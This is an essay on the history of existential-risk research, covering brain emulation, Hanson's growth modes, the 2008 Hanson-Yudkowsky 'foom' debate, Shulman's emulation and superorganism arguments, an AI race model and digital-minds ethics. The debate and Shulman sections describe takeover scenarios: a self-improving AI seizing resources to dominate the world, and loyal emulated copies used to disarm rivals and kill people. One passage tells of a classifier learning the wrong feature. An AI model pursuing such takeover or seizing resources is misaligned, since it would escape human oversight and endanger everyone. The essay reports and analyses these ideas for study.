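Computers have stayed close to the slow trend, which implied that $1 billion would buy level 4 in about 2023, while the fast trend implied 2008. In 2022, Frontier, an American supercomputer that cost around $600 million, became the first to pass 10¹⁸ operations per second on the standard test.

Scanning has improved greatly since 2008, when the only complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of an animal's nervous system was that of a roundworm with 302 neurons. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. Its researchers had also recorded the activity of some 75,000 neurons in the sample while the mouse watched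 videos, the kind of test case Sandberg and Bostrom had asked for. Later that year a team led from the Janelia research campus in Virginia released the connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. The samples are still small compared with a human brain, which has more than a million times the volume of the mouse sample.

A connectome also leaves out much of what an emulation needs. Researchers have run a simple model of the whole fly brain from its wiring, and it correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in tasting sugar and feeding. But they gave all the neurons the same basic properties, so the model shows how flies in general respond without capturing anything an individual fly had learned. Scientists have had the roundworm's wiring diagram since 1986 and still can't fully reproduce its behaviour, partly because the diagram doesn't show how strongly each connection acts.

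In May 2023 the Foresight Institute held another workshop in Oxford on whether emulation could come soon enough to help make advanced AI safe. Sandberg took part. Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, has been working on a revised roadmap.

### Economic growth in a few big jumps

Hanson also thought about the future by looking at very long-run economic growth. In June 1998 he told the Extropians, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, that history looked like a series of periods, each with its own steady growth rate. The next might begin within about fifty years, and the economy might then double in a month to four years. He titled a later announcement *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000) because he found himself predicting a "singularity", the transhumanists' word for a sudden technological transformation of the world.

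Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used estimates of the total value of everything people have produced since about two million BC. For most of that time nearly everyone lived close to subsistence, so population is a fair guide to output. He described each period, or "mode", as exponential growth, which means that output always takes the same time to double. To join an old mode of size x to a new one of size y, he used the formula:

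C(x, y) = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

If a is 1, the two simply add up. A high value makes the change from one mode to the next sharp, and a value near zero makes it gradual. The best fit was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which competed for the same land, and 0.094 for the change to industry. In the revised version of May 2000, the modes are:

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
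|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times |

The industrial figures look odd because the model treats the industrial revolution as a very slow change that was still under way. The world economy was actually doubling about every 15 years.

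Hanson guessed the next doubling time by assuming that the next speed-up would resemble one of the earlier ones. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks, and dividing that by each of the three earlier speed-ups gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The date of the next mode is much less certain. If each mode multiplies output by about as much as the one before it, the next should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Another way of counting gave 2067 or 2075.

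All this rests on three speed-ups, the first of which compares an economy with the size of animals' brains. Hanson had only two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC. He tested his models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and checking their predictions for the next century. His preferred model predicted that output would grow 22-fold, but it actually grew 37-fold. A simpler model, a sum of four exponentials, predicted 35-fold growth.

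The data may show growth speeding up more or less continuously rather than in separate modes. Open Philanthropy describes a history in which the economy has tended to double faster as it gets bigger. Hanson had tried one simple curve of this kind, but it fitted the data worse than his own model and reached infinite output in 2004. Both accounts make a great acceleration seem less absurd. Hanson's is easier to test because he predicts a change that takes only a few years. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he expected this change within a century or so, and thought the economy's doubling time would take no more than five years to fall to a month or less.

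The growth model doesn't depend on emulation, but emulation is a plausible cause of faster growth. Factories can already make machines quickly, but more machines are of limited use without more workers. If factories could make the workers too, the economy might grow as fast as the factories could build copies of themselves.

### The 2008 debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the exchange of November and December 2008, along with some earlier and later pieces. "Foom" is slang for the sound of an AI suddenly shooting up in capability. Both men envisaged rapid change, since even an economy that doubles every month would transform the world within a few years. They disagreed about whether the change would be spread across the economy, or whether one project, or even one machine, could get far enough ahead to take over the world.

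Yudkowsky began with the idea of an optimisation process, something that can find rare good designs among a vast number of useless ones. Natural selection is one, and it is slow because it works by accident. Human brains are another, and a programmer can design in an afternoon what selection might need millions of years to produce. Science and writing help people think, but people have never been able to redesign their own brains, which have stayed much the same since the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite its own code would not have this limit, because each improvement would also make it better at improving itself.

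For example, suppose human programmers take a year to double an AI's ability, and the AI then takes over the work. If it completes the next doubling in six months, the one after in three, and so on, its ability can double any number of times within two years of the start. But if each doubling is also twice as hard as the last, each one still takes a year and there is no explosion. The outcome depends on whether the AI improves faster than the problems get harder.

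Yudkowsky answered that the evolution of humans from their ape-like ancestors didn't seem to need exponentially more time for each step, even though the pressure of natural selection was roughly constant. This evidence is relevant, but it comes from a single family of animals, and engineers improving software may run out of easy gains at a quite different rate. Yudkowsky himself called his comparisons "mere analogic reasoning" and thought they supported only rough predictions.

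Hanson approached the question by asking what could persuade an investor to fund UberTool, an imaginary company that plans to use its tools to improve its tools, in secret, until it can enter and dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew was Doug Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart expected better computer tools to help his team build still better ones, and he was right about what those tools would look like. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson doubted that even seeing a modern computer would have saved the team, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

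Yudkowsky accepted that Engelbart had failed, but thought the feedback loop had been too weak, because better software helped the team only a little and did not change their brains. The example is therefore stronger evidence about human teams with better tools than about a machine that can redesign its own mind.

Hanson also listed conditions that would help one competitor to pull far ahead of the others, such as designs that depend on a few crucial choices, or secrets that rivals can't copy. Yudkowsky agreed with every item and suggested more. They therefore had much the same list of what mattered, and differed mainly on these points:

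| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a mind or an economy more capable? | Many small innovations | Above all, the quality of the process that finds innovations |
| What is the best evidence? | Past growth, and what economists know about innovation | The difference between evolution, brains and a mind that can rewrite itself |
| Could rivals keep up? | Probably, because they trade, copy and poach ideas | Perhaps not, if one AI improves quickly and seizes resources first |

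Hanson objected that Yudkowsky was relying on a new and untested theory. He argued that if improvements to the process of thinking matter most, writing and science should have brought some of the largest increases in growth. But in Hanson's figures, the big jumps came with farming and industry. This test isn't as clear as he wanted, because he had also suggested that science might have produced the industrial mode.

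Hanson and Yudkowsky had spent two years discussing why honest people shouldn't agree to disagree, but they couldn't settle their disagreement over how fast AI would take off. Yudkowsky wrote that Hanson wrongly expected to know what Yudkowsky would say next, and that he did not feel he could predict Hanson either. They debated again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, according to LessWrong Wiki. When the book of their debate came out, a writer at Econlib (2013) sided with Hanson on takeoff but was surprised that Hanson took superintelligence seriously at all.

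### Shulman's objection

Shulman thought Hanson might be wrong even if emulations came first. In his post "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson had described a race in which the leading company would be little more than a year ahead. It would sell emulated workers as soon as they were cheaper than human ones, its secrets would leak, and rivals would follow. The winner might make trillions of dollars, and its country might become as powerful as Britain was after the industrial revolution, but it would not rule the world.

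In the comments, Shulman asked what would happen if the leader kept the workers for itself. It could scan a few brilliant experts who shared its aims and make a million copies of them. At a thousand times human speed, each copy would do about 19 years of work in a week, and the group would do about 19 million years of work. Some of that work would go into making emulations cheaper, which would allow more copies. In a guest post on 22 November, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman argued that a project could start an intelligence explosion this way by emulating its own engineers.

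Hanson doubted that the copies would stay united. He pointed out that twins fight and ideological groups split, and he expected companies to choose people for their earning power, not their loyalty. Shulman answered that a government could test copies thoroughly before trusting them and regularly replace them with earlier saved versions, so that their goals had no time to drift. He also doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it to a private company.

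Hanson had assumed that self-interest would restrain the powerful. Shulman replied that people usually spare a weaker group because they can trade with it or tax it, and that this reason disappears once the group's work is worth less than the cost of keeping its members alive. Hanson said the comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants" and asked whether any social scientist found them plausible. Shulman pointed out that most genocides of the past hundred years had killed members of unusually prosperous minorities, which is roughly what humans would be in a world of poor emulations. He expected a leading power to disarm its rivals first, and to kill only as needed to stop them from catching up.

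Shulman had the better of this exchange. Hanson's reasons for expecting ideas to leak come from workplaces where employees change jobs, talk to friends and disagree with their bosses, and a workforce of carefully chosen copies might do much less of all three. Shulman's argument also didn't depend on Yudkowsky's theory of self-improvement, since his emulations are only as clever as the people they were copied from. But it assumes that the emulations would stay loyal over what would feel to them like many years, and nobody has any experience of that. Shulman later developed the idea in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, which discusses groups of copies whose members are ready to die for the group.

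Yudkowsky also objected to Hanson's expectation that engineers would make emulations many times more efficient without understanding how they worked. He thought that anyone who could cut the cost a thousandfold without driving the emulations insane could also make them smarter, so they would no longer be ordinary people on faster hardware.

### "The Age of Em"

Hanson spent much of the next eight years working out what an economy of emulated people, or "ems", would be like, and published the result in 2016 as *The Age of Em*. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) told an audience of AI enthusiasts that he was applying standard economics and social science to one unusual assumption, and wasn't trying to be original. He kept the problem manageable by considering an early period in which people can copy ems and change their speed, but can't merge them or take them apart.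 He also assumed strong competition and little regulation, because economists predict best under those conditions.

Hanson derived much of the detail from simple calculations. An em's cost is roughly proportional to its speed, so a boss might run 21 times as fast as the staff and do the work of 21 managers without the need to coordinate them. Fast ems also have to live close together to talk without a noticeable delay. A person takes about a tenth of a second to react, and in that time light can travel to a place 15,000 kilometres away and back. That distance shrinks to about 1,000 kilometres for an em at 16 times human speed, about 60 kilometres at 256 times, and about one metre at 16 million times. Hanson therefore expected a few very dense cities, with the fastest ems in the centre.

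Copying would also change working life. In one of Hanson's examples, an emulated plumber makes a thousand copies of himself each morning, and each does a two-hour job. One copy then takes the rest of the day off, and the others end. The remaining copy remembers working only two hours a day, although work takes up about 99% of the time that he and the other copies experience. Ems who were no longer useful could retire and run at a thousandth of normal speed, which would cost very little.

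In Hanson's scenario, most ems would be copies of a few hundred very productive people, and they would earn barely enough to keep running. Ordinary humans could not compete for jobs, but their investments would grow as fast as the economy, which might double every month or faster. Hanson compared these humans to pensioners. We could kill retired people and take their savings, but we don't, partly because the same laws protect everyone else's property. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because pensioners are also protected by being our parents and voting in large numbers, and it does nothing for humans with no savings.

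In *Book Review*, a long essay on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander (2016) wrote that he loved Hanson's book but disagreed with much of it. He was struck by its detail, which included two pages on how people of the future might swear. Hanson had defended long-range forecasting with examples such as an engineer's predictions from 1900 about life a century later. Alexander checked all 28 predictions and judged only eight even partly right. Hanson claimed only that his analysis would be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions were right, and in at least 10% otherwise.

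Alexander's main objection was that AI would come first. In surveys, AI researchers typically expected human-level AI in less than fifty years. Hanson set these forecasts aside because experts he had met informally told him that their own fields had come only 5 to 10% of the way in twenty years, which at a steady pace implies two to four centuries. Yet he accepted a few enthusiasts' estimate that emulation would take about a century. Alexander thought this was a double standard. He also argued that inventors rarely succeed by copying nature in detail. Cars, for example, have no muscles, and aeroplanes don't flap their wings. He was right about the order. By the end of 2026 AI systems could do much of a programmer's work, and nobody had emulated a mouse's brain.

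Alexander also doubted that ems would stay human for long. Hanson expected engineers to make small adjustments to em minds, perhaps including one that suppressed sexual desire. Alexander thought employers would go much further and give their workers permanent artificial concentration, or control their feelings of reward directly. The ems might then care only about the task in front of them. Hanson limited his forecast to an early period in which nobody can take minds apart, which partly answers this objection. But changing someone's mood or attention may not require taking their mind apart, since people already do it with pills.

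In the book, Hanson dismissed a sudden local takeoff as "a super-villain comic book plot". Alexander was a little offended, and replied that it was no stranger than most of civilisation changing from humans to ems within a year or two. Hanson offered to debate him, but Alexander declined because he dislikes debating in real time.

Many readers found the em world horrible. Hanson replied in the book that farmers would have horrified their hunting ancestors, and that our lives would horrify most farmers. He accepted that people might be true to their values in fighting to prevent such a future, but asked them first to look at it as a typical em would. Most ems would enjoy their work, live in comfortable virtual surroundings and never go hungry. Alexander granted that this was hard to fault on utilitarian grounds, because competition would have selected people who were happy to work all the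 time. He still thought he was entitled to defend his own values, however provincial.

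## Carl Shulman's research and advice to donors, 2008 to 2022

Shulman worked for the hedge fund Clarium Capital and the law firm Reed Smith before he became a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI. According to a biography on World Transformed, he studied there how different routes to machine intelligence might turn out. In late 2011 and early 2012 he wrote career advice for 80,000 Hours, including a post on how hard it is to become prime minister of the United Kingdom. In March 2012 he started a blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, where he has written about migration, the food supply after an asteroid impact and the number of neurons in farm animals. By 2021 he was a research associate at FHI and an adviser to Open Philanthropy.

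### Why others credit him so often

Timelines Wiki lists 14 papers by Shulman from 2009 to 2022. He wrote three alone and five with Bostrom, including the one on embryo selection. Much of his other work reached people through blog comments and conversations. In August 2013 he discussed the indirect effects of charity with four others, including Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The written version of that discussion is 13,000 words long. In 2021 the AI researcher Mark Xu turned an interview with Shulman into a LessWrong post. People who learned an idea from Shulman this way often have no paper to cite, so they thank him by name.

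Shulman's influence is easiest to document when he published a proposal that others then carried out, as with donor lotteries. The effect of his advice to grant-makers is harder to judge. Notes of his conversations with GiveWell about global catastrophic risks in 2013 and with Open Philanthropy in 2016 show that both organisations wanted his opinion, but not whether it changed their grants.

Admirers can also give Shulman too much credit. In *[link] Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, a LessWrong member was "mystified" that Hanson kept writing about the economics of uploads without mentioning Shulman's 2010 paper, which had "many of the same ideas". But that paper cites Hanson's 1994 essay for the economics.

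### Emulations as superorganisms

That paper continued the 2008 dispute over whether copies of one person would stay loyal to one another. Shulman had presented the argument at an Oxford seminar in January 2010, announced in the Oxford Martin School's *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010). He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

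Shulman thought such groups would be very productive because their members wouldn't mind deletion. A superorganism could save a worker at her most alert, make a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. This might multiply output several times for work that takes less than an hour. The superorganism could also test a teaching method, or the software equivalent of a drug, on thousands of copies and keep only the best copies. Most experiments on the brain itself would probably leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, so emulations who cared about their own survival would refuse to take part.

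Some people might already be willing. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Others might value a cause above their own lives, as some soldiers do. A few such people would be enough, because in a competitive market even a modest advantage would let their copies outbid everyone else for hardware.

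Shulman also imagined a war in which a surprise attack would completely destroy the enemy, though retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death, but a superorganism could replace its losses on captured hardware and might consider the attack worthwhile.

Loyal copies could police a permanent dictatorship, but they could also enforce peace. Two rival states could send joint teams of copies from both sides to look for forbidden weapons. After each inspection, the team would revert to a version saved before it began, so it couldn't pass on military secrets. Shulman thought that superorganisms might use such methods to form a singleton and end the competition that Bostrom feared would eliminate everything humans value. He therefore recommended choosing and testing the first emulations very carefully.

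Hanson eventually replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He argued that teams and firms often share values strongly but nations much less so, which suggests that maintaining shared values on a large scale takes a lot of resources. Copies who do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned. If a superorganism keeps replacing them with one standard version, it loses their innovations. Hanson thought that property rights and contracts would provide most of the benefits with fewer resources. For example, an emulation could agree before being copied that the copy would end when the copy could no longer pay for its hardware.

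This is a good answer for ordinary business, and it makes a world of a few giant superorganisms look less likely. It is weaker for the war Shulman describes, because no court can make a victorious army keep a contract.

### What human evolution reveals about AI

Shulman's interest in evolutionary history led to his first paper with Bostrom. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers had argued that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too, probably within this century. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Shulman and Bostrom examined two versions of this argument.

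In one version, engineers repeat evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that the world's animals have about 10²⁵ neurons at any time. To simulate a billion years of their activity in one year, a computer would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the model of each neuron is. (Their inputs seem to give 10³⁴ as the lower figure.) The fastest computer at the time could do 10¹⁶. Engineers could skip much of evolution, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, but nobody knew whether this would reduce the computation needed by 5 orders of magnitude or 25.

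The other, more general version is that if evolution produced intelligence without foresight, intelligence can't be very hard to produce. Shulman and Bostrom replied that every observer comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are. Bostrom had already used this selection effect in writing about the Great Filter.

How much this weakens the argument depends on whether your own existence is evidence that many people exist, a question that also divides people over the doomsday argument. Bostrom had rejected the Self-Indication Assumption, the principle that your existence is such evidence.

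If the assumption is right, intelligence is almost certainly not extremely hard to evolve, because far more observers like us would exist if it were easier. Even if other evidence favoured extreme difficulty by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepted the assumption should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve. Many people would see that as a reason to reject the assumption.

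Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, which treats us as random picks from all observers, we have to look for evidence that our own existence doesn't guarantee. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses separately evolved good memories and tool use. So did crows and elephants, whose last common ancestors with humans lived more recently. We could have evolved without any of these animals, so they are evidence that getting from simple nerves to a fairly clever brain isn't extremely hard. However, they may have inherited some lucky feature from the worm, and none of them has reached human intelligence.

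The hard-steps model behind the Great Filter argument provides a little more evidence, because it implies that at most one very improbable step has happened in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument". Human evolution is weak evidence by itself under the Self-Sampling Assumption, but the wider record of animal evolution moderately supports the idea that AI is feasible.

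### A model of an AI race

If AI is feasible, several teams may compete to build it first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Stuart Armstrong was a mathematician at FHI, and Shulman was at MIRI when he worked on the paper.

Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ. It chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

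Suppose there are two teams, neither knows how capable anyone is, and both choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains εse/µ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/2. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

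se/µ = 1/2, so s = µ/(2e)

If this exceeds 1, both teams choose complete safety. When µ and e are both 1, they choose s = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, then with the same µ and e it sets its safety at half its capability. The more capable team wins, and its capability averages two-thirds, so its safety averages one-third and the risk is 67%. If both capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety equal to its lead, because with any more the other team could overtake it by cutting precautions. The lead averages one-third, so the risk is again 67%.

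The formulas give these risks of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk, and more teams usually raise it. The one exception is that extra teams can make the race safer when µ is high, meaning that skill matters much more than cutting corners, and teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. For example, when µ is 6 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2.1% to 0.5%.

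Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing. But Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that secrecy could also make it harder for rivals to trust each other, and the table suggests that greater trust can outweigh the risk from extra information. The risk is 50% for two hostile teams that know nothing, and 42% for two teams that know everything but have half the enmity.

The exact percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts. The model assumes that every team knows how dangerous its shortcuts are, and a team that underestimated the danger would probably take more of them. It also leaves out agreements, although the paper recommends them, along with joint projects and mergers. The model is most useful for showing how teams that all want to avoid a disaster can still make one likely.

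### Advice on giving

Shulman has also written a great deal about how to give money away. *Donor lotteries* (Shulman 2016), his best-known proposal, starts with the example of Alice, a donor with $1,000 to give. She could spend hundreds of hours looking for the best charity, but that time would be worth more than her donation. She is also too small a donor to fund a new organisation or get people to send her proposals.

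A donor lottery solves this by giving Alice a small chance of directing a large sum. In an example from *Mildly Against Donor Lotteries* (2022), about a hundred people each put in $1,000 and one of them, chosen at random, decides where all the money goes. With exactly a hundred donors, Alice has a 1% chance of directing $100,000, so on average she still directs $1,000. If she plans to do 200 hours of research only when she wins, she will do two hours on average.

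Shulman suggested in 2014 that small donors could get the same effect in Las Vegas or on Wall Street. In 2016 he proposed keeping costs down by using a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money for charity until the donor decides where to send it. He ran the first donor lottery with the AI researcher Paul Christiano in early 2017. According to the EA Forum's *Donor lotteries*, the two winners of the January 2022 draw got to allocate $2.5 million.

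The scheme works only if larger donations benefit from more research. Someone who already knows of a good small project in their own field may do better by funding it directly. Most participants also get no practice in choosing charities, and Shulman suggested they could set aside some money to practice with.

He also criticised large donors. Open Philanthropy had considered paying a fixed share of what a charity needed each year, so that a small donor's extra dollar would add a full dollar to the charity's budget. In Reflective Disequilibrium (2016), Shulman explained why this might not work. Suppose the large donor always pays half of the unmet need, and a small donor gives an extra $100. If the unmet need carries over, it is $100 lower the next year, so the large donor gives $50 less that year, $25 less the year after, and so on. Over time, the small donor's gift mostly saves the large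 donor money.

Shulman argued in a 2021 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that governments should do far more about catastrophic risks, even if they ignore future generations. American agencies are willing to spend at least $4 million to save one life, which makes the lives of 330 million Americans worth about $1,300 trillion. If the risk of extinction this century is one in six, as Ord estimated, reducing that risk by a hundredth of its size is worth about $2.2 trillion to the United States alone.

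With a risk of one in 10,000, the same reduction would be worth only $1.3 billion, so the result depends heavily on Ord's estimate. The argument also implies that a pandemic that killed 99% of people would be almost as bad as one that killed everybody, whereas Parfit and Bostrom thought most of the harm would come from losing the last 1%. But a finance ministry could accept the argument without taking a position on population ethics.

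Shulman doubts that caring only about people who will exist whatever we do avoids the huge numbers. In a 2019 post on Reflective Disequilibrium, he gave three ways there could be an astronomical number of such people, or of years in their lives. Medicine might greatly extend the lives of people alive today, distant aliens might already exist, or one person might divide into many. Even a small chance of one of these could dominate the calculation. This argument extends Bostrom's 2003 point about life extension and shares its weakness of relying on unlikely outcomes with enormous stakes.

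### Digital minds with stronger claims than ours

Shulman and Bostrom later asked what we would owe to software that could be happy or suffer. They began with the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment about a "utility monster", a being that gains more from any sacrifice than other people lose. Utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. The first version of their paper, posted in October 2020, had "utility monsters" in its title, but they changed the title about a week later.

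The renamed paper, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020), uses "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and "super-patient" for a being whose interests count for more than a human's because it has a higher moral status. The second idea is more controversial, since many philosophers think no being can have a higher moral status than a human.

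They describe nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. Most simply, digital minds might cost less to keep alive. If the energy that supports one person for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would sustain 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than humans, and so fit many years of experience into one. They might feel much more intense pleasure. Natural selection favored pain that is stronger than pleasure, because an animal can lose all its chances to reproduce in a few seconds in a fire, while no single meal matters that much. Engineers would not have to copy this imbalance. They could also design a mind whose strongest wish is already satisfied, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist.

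These possibilities would also cause problems for non-utilitarians. If digital minds had equal rights to a basic income and could copy themselves in minutes, they would soon exhaust any government's budget. If each had a vote, whoever could afford the most copies would win elections. Shulman and Bostrom answer that if humans could have a baby every few minutes, we would limit reproduction, so similar limits on digital minds need not be unfair.

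They then compare three ways of dividing the world's resources: everything to humans, everything to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For a utilitarian, the last option is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it more than 90% as good as having everything themselves, because an economy of digital minds would be so rich. By agreeing to it in advance, each side would therefore give up little and both would be protected from a much worse result.

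A post written for Arb Research, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, makes eleven criticisms. One is that Shulman and Bostrom confuse the claim that digital minds could easily outnumber us with the claim that individual digital minds get more well-being from a given amount of resources. The first claim doesn't establish the second. This criticism is correct, although Shulman and Bostrom's point about the cost of living doesn't depend on numbers. Another is that a fair state could pay humans a higher basic income because they need more to survive, as it does for disabled people. That would help for a while, but the state couldn't afford any level of basic income for long if the number of claimants could double every day.

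The most important criticism concerns the 90% figure, which Shulman and Bostrom hardly explain. They seem to assume that extra wealth does little for people who are already very rich. But Bostrom had suggested in "Astronomical Waste" that future people might find expensive new ways to live extremely well. If so, a human might lose a lot by accepting 0.01%.

In their next paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman are more generous to humans. They suggest that there is a plausible case for giving present-day humanity a share of perhaps 10%, though they present the paper's many short claims as tentative. They wrote the first draft in 2020 and posted it on Bostrom's website in 2022. The joint inspection teams from Shulman's superorganisms paper reappear here as "treaty bots", AI systems that rivals build or check together to enforce an agreement.

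Much of the paper is about how to treat AI systems. Bostrom and Shulman argued that an AI able to give informed consent should not have to work without it, but that consent isn't enough, because a company could design a mind to agree to misery. They also argued that AI systems that humans restrict for safety reasons might deserve compensation later. To make this possible, they recommended that developers store enough information to reconstruct their most advanced systems, and suggested a storage budget of around 0.1% of what the systems cost to run. They wanted large AI companies to make someone responsible for the interests of digital minds, but thought it was too early to call for government regulation.

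All of this assumes that a computer can have experiences, or at least interests that matter morally. Bostrom and Shulman explicitly accept this, but many philosophers and scientists do not. Even a doubter might support storage as a precaution, since it costs little. Precaution is a much weaker reason to give digital minds votes or most of the world's resources, because if they feel nothing, humans would have made that sacrifice for no one's benefit.

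## How existential risk became a funded field, 2005 to 2021

When FHI started in 2005, human extinction was hardly an academic subject, and the institute had enough money for a few people for three years. By 2020, when Shulman and Bostrom were writing about digital minds, it had grown to around 40 staff and had won a grant of £13.3 million.

### James Martin's gift

James Martin, who made his fortune in computing and wrote more than a hundred books, planned to pay for research on the future at Oxford. Bostrom had already come across him when Julian Savulescu mentioned the plan, and Bostrom put his case to the university's fundraisers. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, which Ough describes as the biggest gift in the university's history up to then. A small part of it went to FHI.

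Martin's money also created a school of other institutes, each working on its own problem. FHI's job was to look for long-term questions the others might miss. According to Sandberg, it had only three paid researchers besides Bostrom in its first years, and they felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise. They published 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, some mainly to satisfy funders.

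### The 2008 conference and book

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) held a four-day conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of serious harm worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. FHI advertised it as a way to increase academic interest in a "neglected area". The speakers included specialists on comets, influenza and nuclear terrorism, along with Hanson and with Yudkowsky, who had no degree. Peter Taylor spoke about insurance. In his abstract in *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* (2008), he promised to explain why insurers' computer models, which work well for many extreme risks, fall short for threats from biotechnology.

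On the first evening, FHI launched *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection Bostrom edited with the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković. Its subjects included asteroids, nuclear war, totalitarianism and nanotechnology. In his chapter on what happens after a disaster, Hanson thought that survivors might have to live as hunter-gatherers, so a refuge should include some people who already know how.

Yudkowsky wrote two chapters, one of which applied research on bias to judgements about disasters. He cited an experiment in which three groups said how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The answers averaged $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If people respond so little to a hundredfold difference, their feelings are a poor guide to the difference between a disaster that kills millions and one that kills everyone.

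In his other chapter, Yudkowsky argues that people misjudge AI because they imagine it with human motives. He also warns that programmers can believe they have taught a machine one thing when it has learned another. His example is a story about army researchers who trained a program to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The program seemed to work, but all the tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days, and it had learned to recognise the weather. The story is probably a legend, but researchers have since documented many real cases of the same mistake.

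### The survey of participants

During the conference Sandberg and Bostrom handed out an informal questionnaire about disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, report the median answers:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
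| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

Participants thought a natural pandemic was a hundred times more likely to kill a billion people than to kill everyone. They thought superintelligent AI was equally likely to do either, which suggests they thought an AI that killed a billion people would probably kill everyone.

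Sandberg and Bostrom wanted readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, which would make the medians too high if some people had left a blank to mean zero. They also warned that people tend to overestimate dangers that come easily to mind. They plotted each answer as a dot but did not say how many people had responded. People who attend a conference on catastrophes probably worry about them more than most experts do.

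For comparison, the British government's 2006 Stern Review of the economics of climate change assumed a 0.1% risk of human extinction each year, or 9.5% over a century. This was only a technical assumption for weighing future benefits against present costs. In 2008 nobody had a much better method for estimating the overall risk, so people kept quoting the 19%.

### Putting limits on disasters nobody has seen

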